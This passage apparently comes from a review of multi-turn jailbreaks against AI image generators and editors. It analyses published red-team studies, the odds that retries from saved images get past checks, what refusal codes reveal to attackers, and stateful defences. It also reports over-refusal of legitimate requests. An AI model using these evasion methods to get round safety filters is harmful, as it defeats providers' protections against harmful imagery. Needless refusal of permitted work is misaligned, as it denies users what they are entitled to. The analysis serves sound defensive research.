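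In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much image editors respond to the picture and how much to the instruction. They took 330 safe and 330 unsafe images from 11 risk categories and paired every image with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three asked the editor to obscure sensitive content, and three asked it to add or emphasise harmful content. Because the instructions were identical for safe and unsafe images, any difference in how the editors treated the two groups had to come from the pictures.

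The table shows how often an edit went through for two of the systems, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini.

| Picture and instruction | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral instruction | 89.4% | 93.2% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral instruction | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Safe picture, harmful instruction | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe picture, harmful instruction | 12.7% | 18.3% |

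Switching from a neutral to a harmful instruction on a safe picture cut the share of edits that went through by about 75 percentage points. Switching from a safe to an unsafe picture with a neutral instruction cut it by only about 15 points, and with a harmful instruction the picture made almost no difference. Yet OpenAI's own moderation tool gave a higher average risk score to unsafe pictures with neutral instructions (0.195) than to safe pictures with harmful instructions (0.113).

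Sexual content was an exception. Across all nine instructions, OpenAI's system allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images in that category but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. In the hate category, it allowed slightly more edits to unsafe images (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%). Yang and colleagues suggest the categories differ because detectors for sexual images are more mature, and because hate and political content depend more on context. The result for sexual content shows that an editing service can take the picture into account.

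Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor, a third system in the study, blocked only 6.8% of requests overall but 61.9% of those involving unsafe sexual images. It allowed 97.9% of harmful instructions on safe pictures and 88.0% of neutral instructions on unsafe ones, so the picture had more influence than the wording. Yang and colleagues nevertheless interpret its blocks as basic text filtering.

It is debatable whether a service should refuse a neutral edit to an unsafe picture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that brightening a violent photograph may create no new harm, but they still count a refusal in the system's favour. Judging only the original picture can also block helpful edits. Google's and OpenAI's systems each refused about a fifth of the requests to obscure or soften content in unsafe images, even though those edits would probably have made the pictures less harmful. A check on the expected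 result would treat the two kinds of edit differently. Under the invented rule, it would block lowering the crown but allow removing it.

Each trial in the study was a single edit to a supplied image, so the results show how a service evaluates one step, not a whole session. The two models are also older than those in Google's and OpenAI's products by late 2026. In Images 2.5, OpenAI analyzes pictures and prompts together to address this kind of weakness, but Yang and colleagues did not test that safeguard.

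### Rules that depend on facts outside the picture

Suppose the policy allowed pictures of crowned cats unless the cat's owner had objected. One of two identical pictures could then break the rule while the other did not, and examining the images alone could not show which.

Real policies contain rules of this kind, particularly about identity and consent. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* describes a large set of prompts whose pictures were generally safe in isolation but might be inappropriate in a wider context. Eighty of the prompts involved Donald Trump, and most of the resulting pictures showed their subjects in situations that could damage their public image. A viewer who did not recognise the person might find nothing wrong with the picture.

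OpenAI considers more convincing deepfakes of real people a new risk of Images 2.5's greater realism. It tests for fabricated or compromising depictions of real people but reports the results in an "other" category that also includes religious satire and jailbreak attempts. The card therefore gives no separate rate for these depictions, where identity and consent matter most.

Earlier turns can supply the missing fact. If the user writes in the first message that the cat belongs to a neighbour who would hate the picture, a monitor that reads the whole conversation can use that information five turns later, unlike an output check that receives only the image. But the user may just as easily claim to own the cat, and a longer history gives the monitor more claims without any way to verify them. If the user never mentions the neighbour, the full transcript won't contain the missing fact, and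 the service would need information from elsewhere, such as a record of consent.

### Would a perfect output check be enough?

Suppose the forbidden content is always visible in the final picture, and let *V* be the set of forbidden images. If the output check blocks every image in *V*, none of them reaches the user, whatever the requests, the memory or the image model, so the steps that led to the image don't matter.

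This reasoning is valid, and the attack that Zhao and colleagues describe is consistent with it. They note that a successful attack needs both a series of prompts that pass the input check and an image that passes the output check. Splitting a request over several turns helps with the prompts, but it does not in itself make the crowned cat in the final image harder to recognize.

In a multi-turn image session, the service assembles the pieces itself, so the provider has the complete image before the user does. A text service may not have this advantage. In the attack that Glukhov and colleagues call Mosaic Prompts, the user asks for harmless pieces in separate contexts and assembles them privately, so no filter receives the whole. An image provider also loses the advantage if the user does the assembly, for example by generating a cat and a crown as separate pictures and pasting them together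 in an image editor.

The argument that a perfect output check would stop multi-turn attacks depends on three conditions. The image alone must determine whether it breaks the rule, the check must run on every image the user receives, and it must recognise every violation. Rules about identity and consent don't meet the first condition. Harm spread over several images doesn't meet it either. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies this kind of harm in stories built panel by panel.

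Existing checks are furthest from meeting the condition that they recognise every violation. When the image check misses some violations, the sequence of prompts can affect whether a forbidden image gets through. In OpenAI's instant-mode test of Images 2.0, 3.9% of the violating images got past both the prompt check and the image check. If splitting the requests made the prompt check useless and changed nothing else, that share would rise to 12.7%, the share that the image check missed. Retries would give the user further chances. The calculation is only an illustration, since OpenAI did not run these prompts as multi-turn conversations, but it shows why the prompt check still matters when the image check is strong.

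Output checks can also be weaker on combinations than on single objects. The pictures from the second and third turns of the cat conversation both contain a cat, a cushion, a table and a crown, so a check that only lists objects would have to block both or allow both. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) tested existing filters on harmful combinations of harmless concepts and found this kind of weakness. The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, failed to detect them, and a detector for sexual and other unsafe images detected only 0.60% of them.

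Pairing a text filter with a broader image detector raised recall to 92.1% in the same tests. Most of that performance depended on the text filter, which works from the prompt. In a multi-turn session, the filter would receive the complete prompt only if it ran after the memory component.

Some of the edits tested by Yang and colleagues were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness of an unsafe picture. These edits leave the content in place, so the result should be about as objectionable as the original. Google's and OpenAI's systems nevertheless returned an image in roughly three-quarters of the trials that paired an unsafe picture with a neutral edit. An output check that agreed with the study's labels and missed nothing would have blocked nearly all of these images. However, the providers' own rules may be more permissive than those labels, and the systems may have made some pictures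 milder while editing them. Yang and colleagues recorded whether each system returned an image but did not grade the images, so their results cannot show how often an output check failed.

A check that blocked every picture would have perfect recall for crowned cats, but the service would be unusable. The provider also needs a low false-positive rate, which is difficult to achieve when the permitted picture and the forbidden one differ only in where the crown is.

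### How text chatbots differ

In an image generator, what earlier turns add stays in the picture. For example, a cushion added in the first turn is still under the cat in the third. Multi-turn jailbreaks of text chatbots generally use the earlier turns differently. In Crescendo, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, a gradually developed setting weakens the model's safety constraints before the unsafe request arrives in the final turn. That setting is mostly background and has little effect on the content of the answer.

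Zhao and colleagues conclude that methods designed for text chatbots do not transfer well to image generators, because image models use prompts differently. The whole prompt steers the picture, so details from successive turns accumulate in the image. A long fictional frame that might make a chatbot less likely to refuse would add unwanted scenery to an image or pull it away from what the user wanted.

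Better editing, which OpenAI claims for Images 2.5, may make it easier to build a forbidden image from permitted steps. A user restoring a family photograph needs earlier changes to survive later ones, and so does someone adding permitted details one at a time to make a forbidden image. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between a model's image-making score and its rate of harmful images, which is consistent with this. But the correlation comes from only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

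Refusals of text and image requests also differ in kind. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 itself explicitly declined in most of the cases where it refused to produce text. For image requests, every refusal by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request or returned an error. A persuasive story can make a model gradually less likely to refuse, but it has less effect when a separate filter makes the decision.

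Accumulation can help a defender because the latest picture in an image session often contains the combined result, so checking that picture can catch a violation that took many turns to build. In text conversations, the harmful information may be spread across several replies. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which studies chatbots that accept pictures and reply in text, therefore uses an evaluator that scores all the replies so far together when generating unsafe conversations for its dataset.

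The two kinds of attack can overlap. Huang and colleagues include splitting a goal into harmless questions among the strategies used against text-producing systems. Zhao and colleagues, however, argue that image models have no identity or persona for a story to influence. That is reasonable for a separate image model that receives only a prompt. With native image generation, the model that generates the picture also receives the conversation, and OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-4o's image generator lists refusals by the chat model among its safeguards. In such a system, an early turn could both weaken a later refusal and add something to the picture.

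## What intermediate images and refusals reveal

Each turn of an image conversation gives the user a picture or a refusal, and either one reveals something about the system. If a user asks for a crown "by the cat" and the service draws it on the cushion, the picture shows how the service interpreted "by", and a user who meant the table can correct it in the next message. Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, recommends multi-turn conversation for refining images. Someone trying to make a forbidden picture gets the same feedback.

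Google's Gemini 3 image models make up to two interim images to test a composition, and developers can retrieve them along with text about the model's reasoning. Output checks therefore have to cover the interim images as well as the final one.

A refusal shows roughly where a limit lies. If the service draws a crown beside the cat but refuses to put it on the cat's head, the limit is somewhere between those two requests. A reply that can only be "passed" or "failed" carries at most one bit of information. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who gets only this much, since every failure produces the same notice. Google Cloud gives developers more information, because a block by one of its filters can come with a support code. It lists 23 codes in 13 categories, such as violence or celebrities, and all but one also show whether the filter acted on the prompt or on the image. Counting success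 as one more outcome, a reply with a single code carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, and in practice less, because some outcomes are much more common than others.

A user can continue from an accepted image even after the service refuses a later edit. If it won't move the crown, for example, the user still has the picture with the crown on the table. Google's developer tools let users specify which stored interaction a request follows. Honest users need this too, since they would otherwise lose all their earlier work after one failed edit.

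### How saved positions change the odds

Suppose a forbidden picture takes *k* steps, and each step passes the checks with probability *p*. If any refusal ends the attempt, every step must pass the first time, and the chance of success is

*p*ᵏ.

Now suppose the user may try each step up to *m* times, always from the last accepted image. A step fails only if all *m* tries fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The chance of completing all *k* steps is therefore

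(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, the first formula gives a 6.25% chance that all four steps succeed. Allowing three tries per step raises the chance of success to 87.5% for each step and about 59% for all four.

Part of that increase comes from having more tries. A user who could attempt the whole sequence three times, starting over after any refusal, would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0625)³, or 17.6%. This user and the one with saved positions can each send at most 12 requests, so the saved positions account for the difference between 17.6% and 59%. Without a limit on tries, a user with saved positions would need eight requests on average, compared with 30 for a user who had to start over after every refusal.

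### Why real checks break the assumption

These formulas assume that every try has the same chance of passing, regardless of earlier results. But real checks often return the same result for the same request. In *Worried about being banned*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that DALL·E 3 refused the prompt "cross-stitch giraffe" every time. Anthropic says in *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide to its Claude text models, that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. If repeats always got the same result as the first try, the chance of success would stay at 6.25% however many tries were made. A repeat is more likely to get a different result from an output check, because an image model can draw different pictures from one prompt.

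Learning from a refusal has the opposite effect, raising the chance of success. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, distinguishes independent attempts, which only resample an attack, from sequential ones, in which the attacker reads each reply and adapts. If the chance of passing rose from 50% to 60% and then 70% over three tries, each step would have a 94% chance of passing, and all four would have a 78% chance. The 59% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit.

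Some steps are also more likely to be blocked than others. In the cat conversation, the last step completes the violation, so a check on the result is far more likely to block it than the earlier steps. If the first three steps each pass 95% of the time and the last passes only 5% of the time, an attacker with three tries per step has about a 14% chance of success. Almost all of the protection comes from the last step, so a provider gains more by making that check reliable than by tightening the earlier ones.

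### The trail that refusals leave

The provider learns from refusals as well. If each refusal has an independent 10% chance of triggering a review, eight refusals trigger at least one with probability

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

Eight is also the most refusals a successful attempt can contain in the four-step example, with two before each pass. The average successful attempt has about 2.3, and roughly 20% of successful attempts would trigger a review. If a review ended the attempt at once, the chance of success would fall from 59% to 47%, a modest reduction for a fairly vigilant provider.

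Refusals are stronger evidence when a provider counts them across conversations. Ten successful attempts would contain about 23 refusals on average and have a 91% chance of triggering a review. The independence assumption is doubtful here too. A reviewer has more reason to suspect a second refusal on the same subject than the first, but software that misreads one refused request may misread the next seven in the same way.

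Honest users get refused too. In OpenAI's 2025 test of GPT-4o's image generator, the full set of safeguards wrongly refused 0.7% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 requests would get about seven wrongful refusals and have a 52% chance of a review. Judged only by the number of refusals, this person looks much like the attacker in the example. The share of requests refused separates them far better, because it is 0.7% for the honest user and about half for the attacker.

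### How much a refusal should explain

A refusal without a reason is most frustrating when the request was harmless. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* reports that users received warnings for requests such as a cat with a cowboy hat and boots. Text systems make similar mistakes. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate conversations from a sanctioned cybersecurity competition, though the rate for image services may be quite different.

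Even a short reason for a refusal can help the user. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer asks why the service blocked a portrait of a man called John Smith in a sharp suit. The error message said that the images broke the usage guidelines and suggested rephrasing, without identifying the problem. But it included a support code that Google's table lists under "Celebrity", so the common name was a likely cause. Someone trying to depict a real celebrity would also learn from this code that the filter had detected the attempt.

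Man and colleagues measured this trade-off in agents that carry out tasks such as changing a payment. A guardrail checked each proposed action, and a simulated attacker could alter what the agent read and see every refusal. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guardrail gave one fixed refusal message and 39.3% when it wrote an explanation for each case, even though its instructions told it not to reveal how it detected a problem. The explanations raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack only from 58.6% to 60.1%.

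The researchers then developed written guidance for the guardrail by testing it repeatedly against an attacker that also improved. Attack success fell to 31.1%, and legitimate completion rose to 68.4%. That guidance changed both the guardrail's decisions and its messages. A separate comparison, with a stronger model as the guardrail, kept the learned decisions and only replaced the fixed refusal with learned explanations. Legitimate completion rose from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success went from 22.6% to 22.1%. Explanations can therefore help honest users with little added risk, but their wording matters a great deal.

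This may not carry over well to images. The guardrail in these comparisons had a trusted copy of the user's original request, and a good message could remind the agent what that request covered. In an image conversation, the person who reads the refusal also made the request, and the service has no separate record of what an honest user would have wanted. It does have a published content policy, so telling the user that it doesn't draw crowned cats only repeats a rule that anyone can look up. Reporting a score of 0.52 against a threshold of 0.5 would show the user how the check works. Naming the rule and withholding the score therefore seems the better default, though even naming the rule confirms that the check recognised the content.

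Providers already differ in how much they reveal about filtering decisions. For Imagen, an image model that Google offers separately from Gemini, Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists reason codes as on by default. Developers can also turn on rounded scores, off by default, for 12 subjects, including violence and politics. These scores accompany material that the filters have allowed, so developers can get information about accepted images as well as refused ones. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's guide for developers, a refusal came with no additional message, but the current version describes a category and a short explanation.

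Explaining a refusal can also reveal private information. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a study of text agents, counted 52 trials in which a model leaked a protected value. In 27 of them, the model quoted the value while refusing the request. An image service could make the same mistake if it refused to generate a picture of a crowned cat and named the owner who had objected.

### Keeping or discarding the refused request

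When a service discards a refused request, the next attempt starts without that request in the conversation. VisionFlow, the simulated generator built by Zhao and colleagues, works this way, so its retries are closer to independent, as the retry formula assumes. Later checks in the conversation also have no record that the user has just asked for something forbidden.

Keeping a refused request in the conversation can block honest users. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a turn that its classifiers have refused, or to clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Someone who asked for a cat with a crown, accepted the refusal and then asked for a cat without one could keep getting refusals until the software removed the earlier message.

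A provider can avoid both problems by removing the request from the model's context and keeping it in a separate record for the safety checks. The guardrail in *FORK* receives a record of its earlier decisions, which helps it stay consistent when an attacker tries another route to a rejected action. With such a record, the user could go on to make a plain cat, and the safety checks would detect that the next request for a crown was a repeat.

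### Limits on repeated refusals

Researchers developed a related defence for image classifiers, which attackers often query with many slightly different versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes judging the sequence of queries from an account instead of each query alone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual mechanism. The service stores past queries, compares each new query with them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity passes a threshold. One such defence, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

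*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes, however, that some known attacks get past Blacklight and that similar but harmless pictures, such as security camera stills, may trigger false alarms. It adds that per-account limits are less effective against someone with several accounts. The false alarms would be worse in image editing, where almost every honest session is a run of similar requests. A provider could count only similar requests that follow a refusal, but people also rephrase harmless requests that fail, as Google's error message advised the developer with the John Smith portrait to do.

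The penalty for violations matters as much as their number. According to Microsoft's *What is Image Creator?*, repeated violations may lead to an automatic temporary suspension, and several suspensions to a permanent restriction. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* quotes a refusal notice that warned users of suspension and invited them to report mistakes, but gave no specific reason for the block.

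A warning like that is hard to act on if the user can't see what the service refused. Contributors to the OpenAI forum thread worry about bans for this reason. The API returns the service's reworded prompt only when the request succeeds, so a user may receive a violation for wording that the service added and never disclosed.

OpenAI's penalties for users of its text models vary in severity. For suspicious cybersecurity activity above a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access. If the developer supplies an identifier for each user, this can apply to one person, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it can apply to the whole organisation. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI can block an identifier and currently has no way to unblock it. Image checks sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as pictures of giraffes, so a temporary limit with an appeal is easier to justify than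 a permanent one. Clear refusals also help with appeals, because OpenAI asks users who report a mistaken block to include the exact safety message.

### Offering a safe substitute

A provider can also steer a forbidden request towards a permitted picture, as OpenAI does with safe completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how the training works for text models. Each response receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the training reward is

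*r* = *h* × *s*.

The reward multiplies helpfulness by safety. With invented scores, a fully helpful answer that seriously breaks the rules earns 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with a reason and a useful alternative might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore rewards the model for explaining and redirecting when it can't comply. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, Yuan and colleagues found that this training improved safety on requests with both harmless and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. They graded each response separately, so the results don't show what a user could learn from a series of alternatives.

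When a service substitutes a different image without saying so, its limits are harder to locate. If the crown stays on the table, the user can't tell whether the service declined to move it or misunderstood the instruction. An honest user has the same problem and may spend several more turns on an edit that will never succeed. Windows Latest (2024) quotes a user of Microsoft's image tools who complained of childish, cartoonish results and would have preferred an outright block. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell from such a picture whether a safeguard or a weak model was responsible.

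Showing a substitute image instead of refusing also leaves the provider with no refusal to log. A limit that counts only refusals would miss a user who asked for a crowned cat 20 times and received 20 pictures of a cat beside a crown, unless the service recorded each change to the request. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which concerns text models, keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and a safe alternative. An image service could do the same by showing the permitted picture with a line explaining that it left the crown off the cat because of its content policy.

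## What controlled tests have measured

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a forbidden image. In a multi-turn test, an attempt can mean one series of edits or all the series a tester tries for one forbidden picture. Counting the second way can more than double the rate. Tests also differ in who decides whether a picture is harmful, and in whether the testers also asked for the same picture directly. Without that comparison, a high success rate may only mean that the service blocks few direct requests.

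### The first tests on commercial services

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early multi-turn test of four commercial services. Hired annotators wrote requests for harmful pictures in nine categories, including violence, hate speech and animal abuse. The researchers kept the 150 requests that all four services refused and split each into several alternative series of edits, 1,070 in total, which they entered by hand on the official websites. Three annotators decided by majority vote whether the service had complied and whether the result was harmful. Separately, the researchers used GPT-4 to assess the same two points.

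| Service | Success per series, human judges | Success per series, GPT-4 as judge | Success per request, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 51.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 64.6% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 31.6% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 25.1% | 60% |

The last column is much higher because a request counts as a success if any of its series worked. Suppose testers split each of ten requests in seven ways and 19 of the 70 series succeed, a rate of 27% per series. If those 19 successes come from six requests, the rate per request is 60%.

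The requests had about seven series each. If every series had the same independent chance of success, the 27.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro would give at least one success on

1 − 0.724^7.13 ≈ 90%

of requests. The actual figure was 60%, so the successes were concentrated on some requests, while others resisted every series. The sample is also small. With 50 requests, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

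Wang and colleagues compare these per-request rates with five single-message jailbreaks, none of which worked on more than 14% of the 50 requests. The comparison favours the multi-turn attack, which had about seven chances per request, while each single-message jailbreak appears to have had one. Direct requests scored zero on every service only because the researchers had already discarded any request that a service accepted. Some refused requests might have passed on another try, so a fairer baseline would repeat each direct request as many times as the researchers tried the split version.

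Only 19.3% of the prompt sets involved images without words. The rest involved text in the picture, such as an offensive slogan. The rates therefore mostly measure whether a service would draw forbidden text and are weaker evidence of whether it would draw a forbidden scene, such as a cat wearing a crown.

The researchers had planned to include Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but both accepted more than 85% of the original requests without any splitting, so a multi-turn test would have had almost nothing to measure.

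OpenAI and Google have since replaced all four services. The 2024 version of GPT-4o predates the native image generation that OpenAI added in March 2025. The results are best read as evidence that services that refused direct requests still had this weakness in 2024.

### A simulated generator with adjustable checks

Zhao and colleagues built VisionFlow, a simulated chat generator that let them change the safety checks while keeping the image model the same. In the main test, it generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5, kept a full transcript as its memory, and used OpenAI's moderation tools to check both the messages and the finished images. The attack software split each request over several turns and could respond to refusals, up to a fixed number of messages. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify whether the pictures were unsafe, after a preliminary comparison of its classifications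 with human judgements.

On a set of 100 prompts, the multi-turn attack succeeded 32.3% of the time. The best earlier method, SneakyPrompt, which puts the whole request into one message, succeeded 12.3% of the time. The researchers emphasise this 20-point gain. On a second set of only 30 prompts, the gain was smaller, with 28.7% for the multi-turn attack and 16.7% for the best earlier method on that set.

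Another comparison isolates the effect of splitting a request across turns more directly. When the researchers had a language model reword each request in the second set as a single message, 16.7% succeeded, 12 points below the full method. They also adapted a multi-turn attack designed for text chatbots. It succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first set and 5.3% on the second, which supports their claim that such attacks transfer poorly to image generators.

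In these tests, checking the text of each turn added little protection. With OpenAI's text check alone, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time on the second set. With the image check alone, it succeeded 30.7% of the time, and adding the text check lowered that by only two percentage points, to 28.7%. With another image check, LlavaGuard, used alone, the attack succeeded 22.7% of the time, less often than with any of the seven text-and-image pairs tested.

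These differences are uncertain because the second set is so small. In the same experiment, the attack succeeded 36.0% of the time against an image classifier alone, but 43.7% of the time when a text check was added to the same classifier. An extra check should not make an attack easier, so a difference of nearly eight points can probably arise by chance.

The unit behind the percentages is also unclear. A rate of 28.7% on 30 prompts would be 8.6 prompts, so the figures must average several runs or several pictures per prompt. Repetition reduces the effect of the image model's randomness on the results, but it doesn't make 30 prompts more representative of forbidden requests in general.

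The results for different types of memory are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report that first attempts succeeded on 40% of the 30 prompts with a full transcript and 30% with a summary. They conclude that memory that better preserves the user's intent also helps an attacker more. But their main result for a full transcript on the same prompts is 28.7%. When they later reused successful series, the summary had a higher success rate than the transcript, at 25.7% compared with 21.3%. The retrieval type had the lowest reuse rates on both prompt sets, at 18.7% and 18.0%. This is consistent with a memory that can fail to pass on an earlier turn, although such a memory would lose permitted details as well as forbidden ones.

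### From the simulation to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

Zhao and colleagues then entered the series they had developed on VisionFlow into three commercial services. They report success rates of 48.0% for ChatGPT, 52.3% for Gemini and 56.7% for Grok. SneakyPrompt's rates on the same services were between 18.7% and 27.3%, about 30 percentage points lower than the multi-turn attack's on each.

Oddly, all three commercial rates are well above the rates in the simulation where the researchers developed the attack. The services may have had weaker checks than VisionFlow or followed instructions better. Or the researchers may have carried over only the series that had already succeeded in the simulation. The rates would then measure how often a working attack transfers, and a new request would be less likely to succeed. It is unclear from the description of the test which requests they counted.

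The first service also may not have used the image model the researchers name. They describe it as DALL·E 3 with ChatGPT 5, but OpenAI had already introduced native image generation to ChatGPT by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the test may have reached a newer generator. The researchers reported their findings to the three providers before publication, and the providers may have changed their checks in response.

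### One target, several ways of asking

In UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues addressed the main weakness of the earlier tests, the lack of a fair direct request, by turning each description of a forbidden picture into four kinds of request:

- one text prompt
- one edit to a supplied picture
- one request to combine two supplied pictures
- a four-turn session that begins with a harmless picture and edits it three times

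The set was not limited to requests that the services had refused. If the multi-turn session produces more harmful pictures than the text prompt, the difference must come from how the request is made or from how well each version expresses the same target.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the material. Two expert reviewers checked that each description fit its category and that each version could plausibly lead to the intended picture, and a third settled disagreements. The headline total of 6,802 requests implies 781 target pictures, but a more detailed count in the appendix gives 862. The targets cover seven categories, including violence, forged documents and copyright. The final rate is an average over categories, so each category has equal weight regardless of how many targets it contains.

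The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and 13 open models. The Gemini 2.5 model used for images was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana. Ten of the 15 systems could carry out the four-turn task. Three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL, each classified the results as harmful or not, and the published rate averages their classifications.

The increase from a text prompt to four turns was 4.9 points for GPT-5 and 9.9 for Gemini, and much of it appeared after a single edit. The table shows each of the three judges' verdicts separately.

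| System | Judge | One text prompt | One edit | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 Nano | 28.5% | 32.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL | 23.4% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 | Average | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.4% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5 Nano | 48.9% | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | 37.7% | 45.0% | 46.4% |
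| Gemini 2.5 | Average | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

On both systems, all three judges flagged more pictures as harmful after four turns than after a text prompt. The average was also 2.3 points higher after four turns than after one edit on each system, but one judge, GPT-5 Nano, flagged slightly fewer pictures after four turns on both.

With 781 targets, chance could easily produce a difference of 2.3 points. If the two groups were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Gemini. The true standard error may be smaller because both groups used the same targets, but it can't be calculated from the published averages. The 9.9-point gap between a text prompt and four turns on Gemini is about four standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance, while the 4.9-point gap on GPT-5 is about two standard errors.

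Most of the measured increase for Gemini, and about half of it for GPT-5, came with the move from describing a picture to editing one. The extra turns added less. Combining two supplied pictures in one request was the worst case for GPT-5, at 34.8%, but slightly safer than a text prompt for Gemini, at 43.5%. A provider that improved only its handling of long conversations would not address these one-turn requests.

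The rates also varied by subject. Averaged across GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the open model OmniGen2, they were relatively low for sexual and disturbing content, and highest for one type of violent image and for illicit or dangerous content. The low rates for sexual content match OpenAI's own tests, in which its checks blocked most such requests.

### What the four-turn task leaves open

Lee and colleagues present the four-turn task as a way to find out whether a safety filter follows the conversation or judges each turn alone. Their description of the task makes it doubtful that the test can answer this. With *T* for a text instruction and *Y* for a picture, they write it as

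*T*₁ → *Y*₁, then *Y*₁ + *T*₂ → *Y*₂, and so on up to *Y*₄.

In the paper's shorter formula, each edit receives only the previous picture and the new instruction. The paper's more general definition also includes the full conversation history. If the researchers followed the shorter formula, even a filter that could read the whole conversation would have received only the last picture and instruction. The results would still describe repeated editing, but not how well a service uses earlier messages to detect a violation.

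The sessions also followed a fixed script, which makes the success rates easier to compare between systems. The rates are probably lower than a persistent attacker would achieve, because a real user could reword an instruction after a refusal or ask for a correction when the picture came out wrong. The researchers wrote every session with a forbidden picture as the goal, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary editing sessions end in one.

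The researchers generated the supplied pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the same model they later tested as Gemini 2.5, and discarded any scenario in which it refused to make one. This may have removed cases that it would also have blocked in the test, which would make it look less safe than GPT-5. The effect is probably too small to explain all of the 22.6-point difference between the two systems in the four-turn task.

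Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5 through its developer interface, and the ChatGPT app may have given different results if it ran different checks. They found that most of GPT-5's harmless outcomes were refusals, so its lower rate depended heavily on blocking. The test included no harmless sessions, so it did not measure how many legitimate edits the same filters would refuse.

### How far the three judges agreed

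To check the automated judges, Lee and colleagues asked three people to rate a sample of the results on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 meant a refusal, 1 a harmless result and 3 a high-risk one. They averaged the ratings for each combination of system and task, which gave 20 averages. The correlation between these human averages and the combined averages of the three automated judges was 0.962, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

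The correlation is good evidence that the judges ranked systems and tasks in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence that the percentages are right, because two judges' scores can correlate perfectly even if one judge always gives higher scores. Because it compares averages, it also doesn't show how often a judge and a person agreed about an individual picture.

The human check covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen models. The judges' ratings differed most for systems outside that group. For SEED-X, an open model, the share of harmful pictures after four turns was 2.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 27.6% with Qwen2.5-VL and 39.0% with GPT-5 Nano. The published figure of 23.0% is the average of the three. For OmniGen2, the judges' figures ranged from 6.7% to 29.4%. The researchers maintain that the choice of judge has minimal effect, which is reasonable for the ranking of systems but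 not for rates like these.

All three judge models come from companies whose systems were tested. On the four-turn task, GPT-5 Nano reported more harmful pictures than Gemini 2.5 Pro did for nine of the ten systems, all except GPT-5. This could suggest a bias towards a related model, but GPT-5 Nano also gave GPT-5's results a higher average risk rating than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, which is evidence against such a bias. A larger human sample would be needed to determine whether the bias exists.

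The risk rating scores a refusal 0 and a harmless picture 1, so a system that never refuses gets a worse rating even when it does no harm. SEED-X produced a smaller share of harmful pictures than GPT-5 after four turns (23.0% against 31.3%), but its average rating was worse (1.38 against 0.97). The share of harmful pictures is the better measure of how often a forbidden picture reaches the user.

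### Single edits, with and without the user's intent

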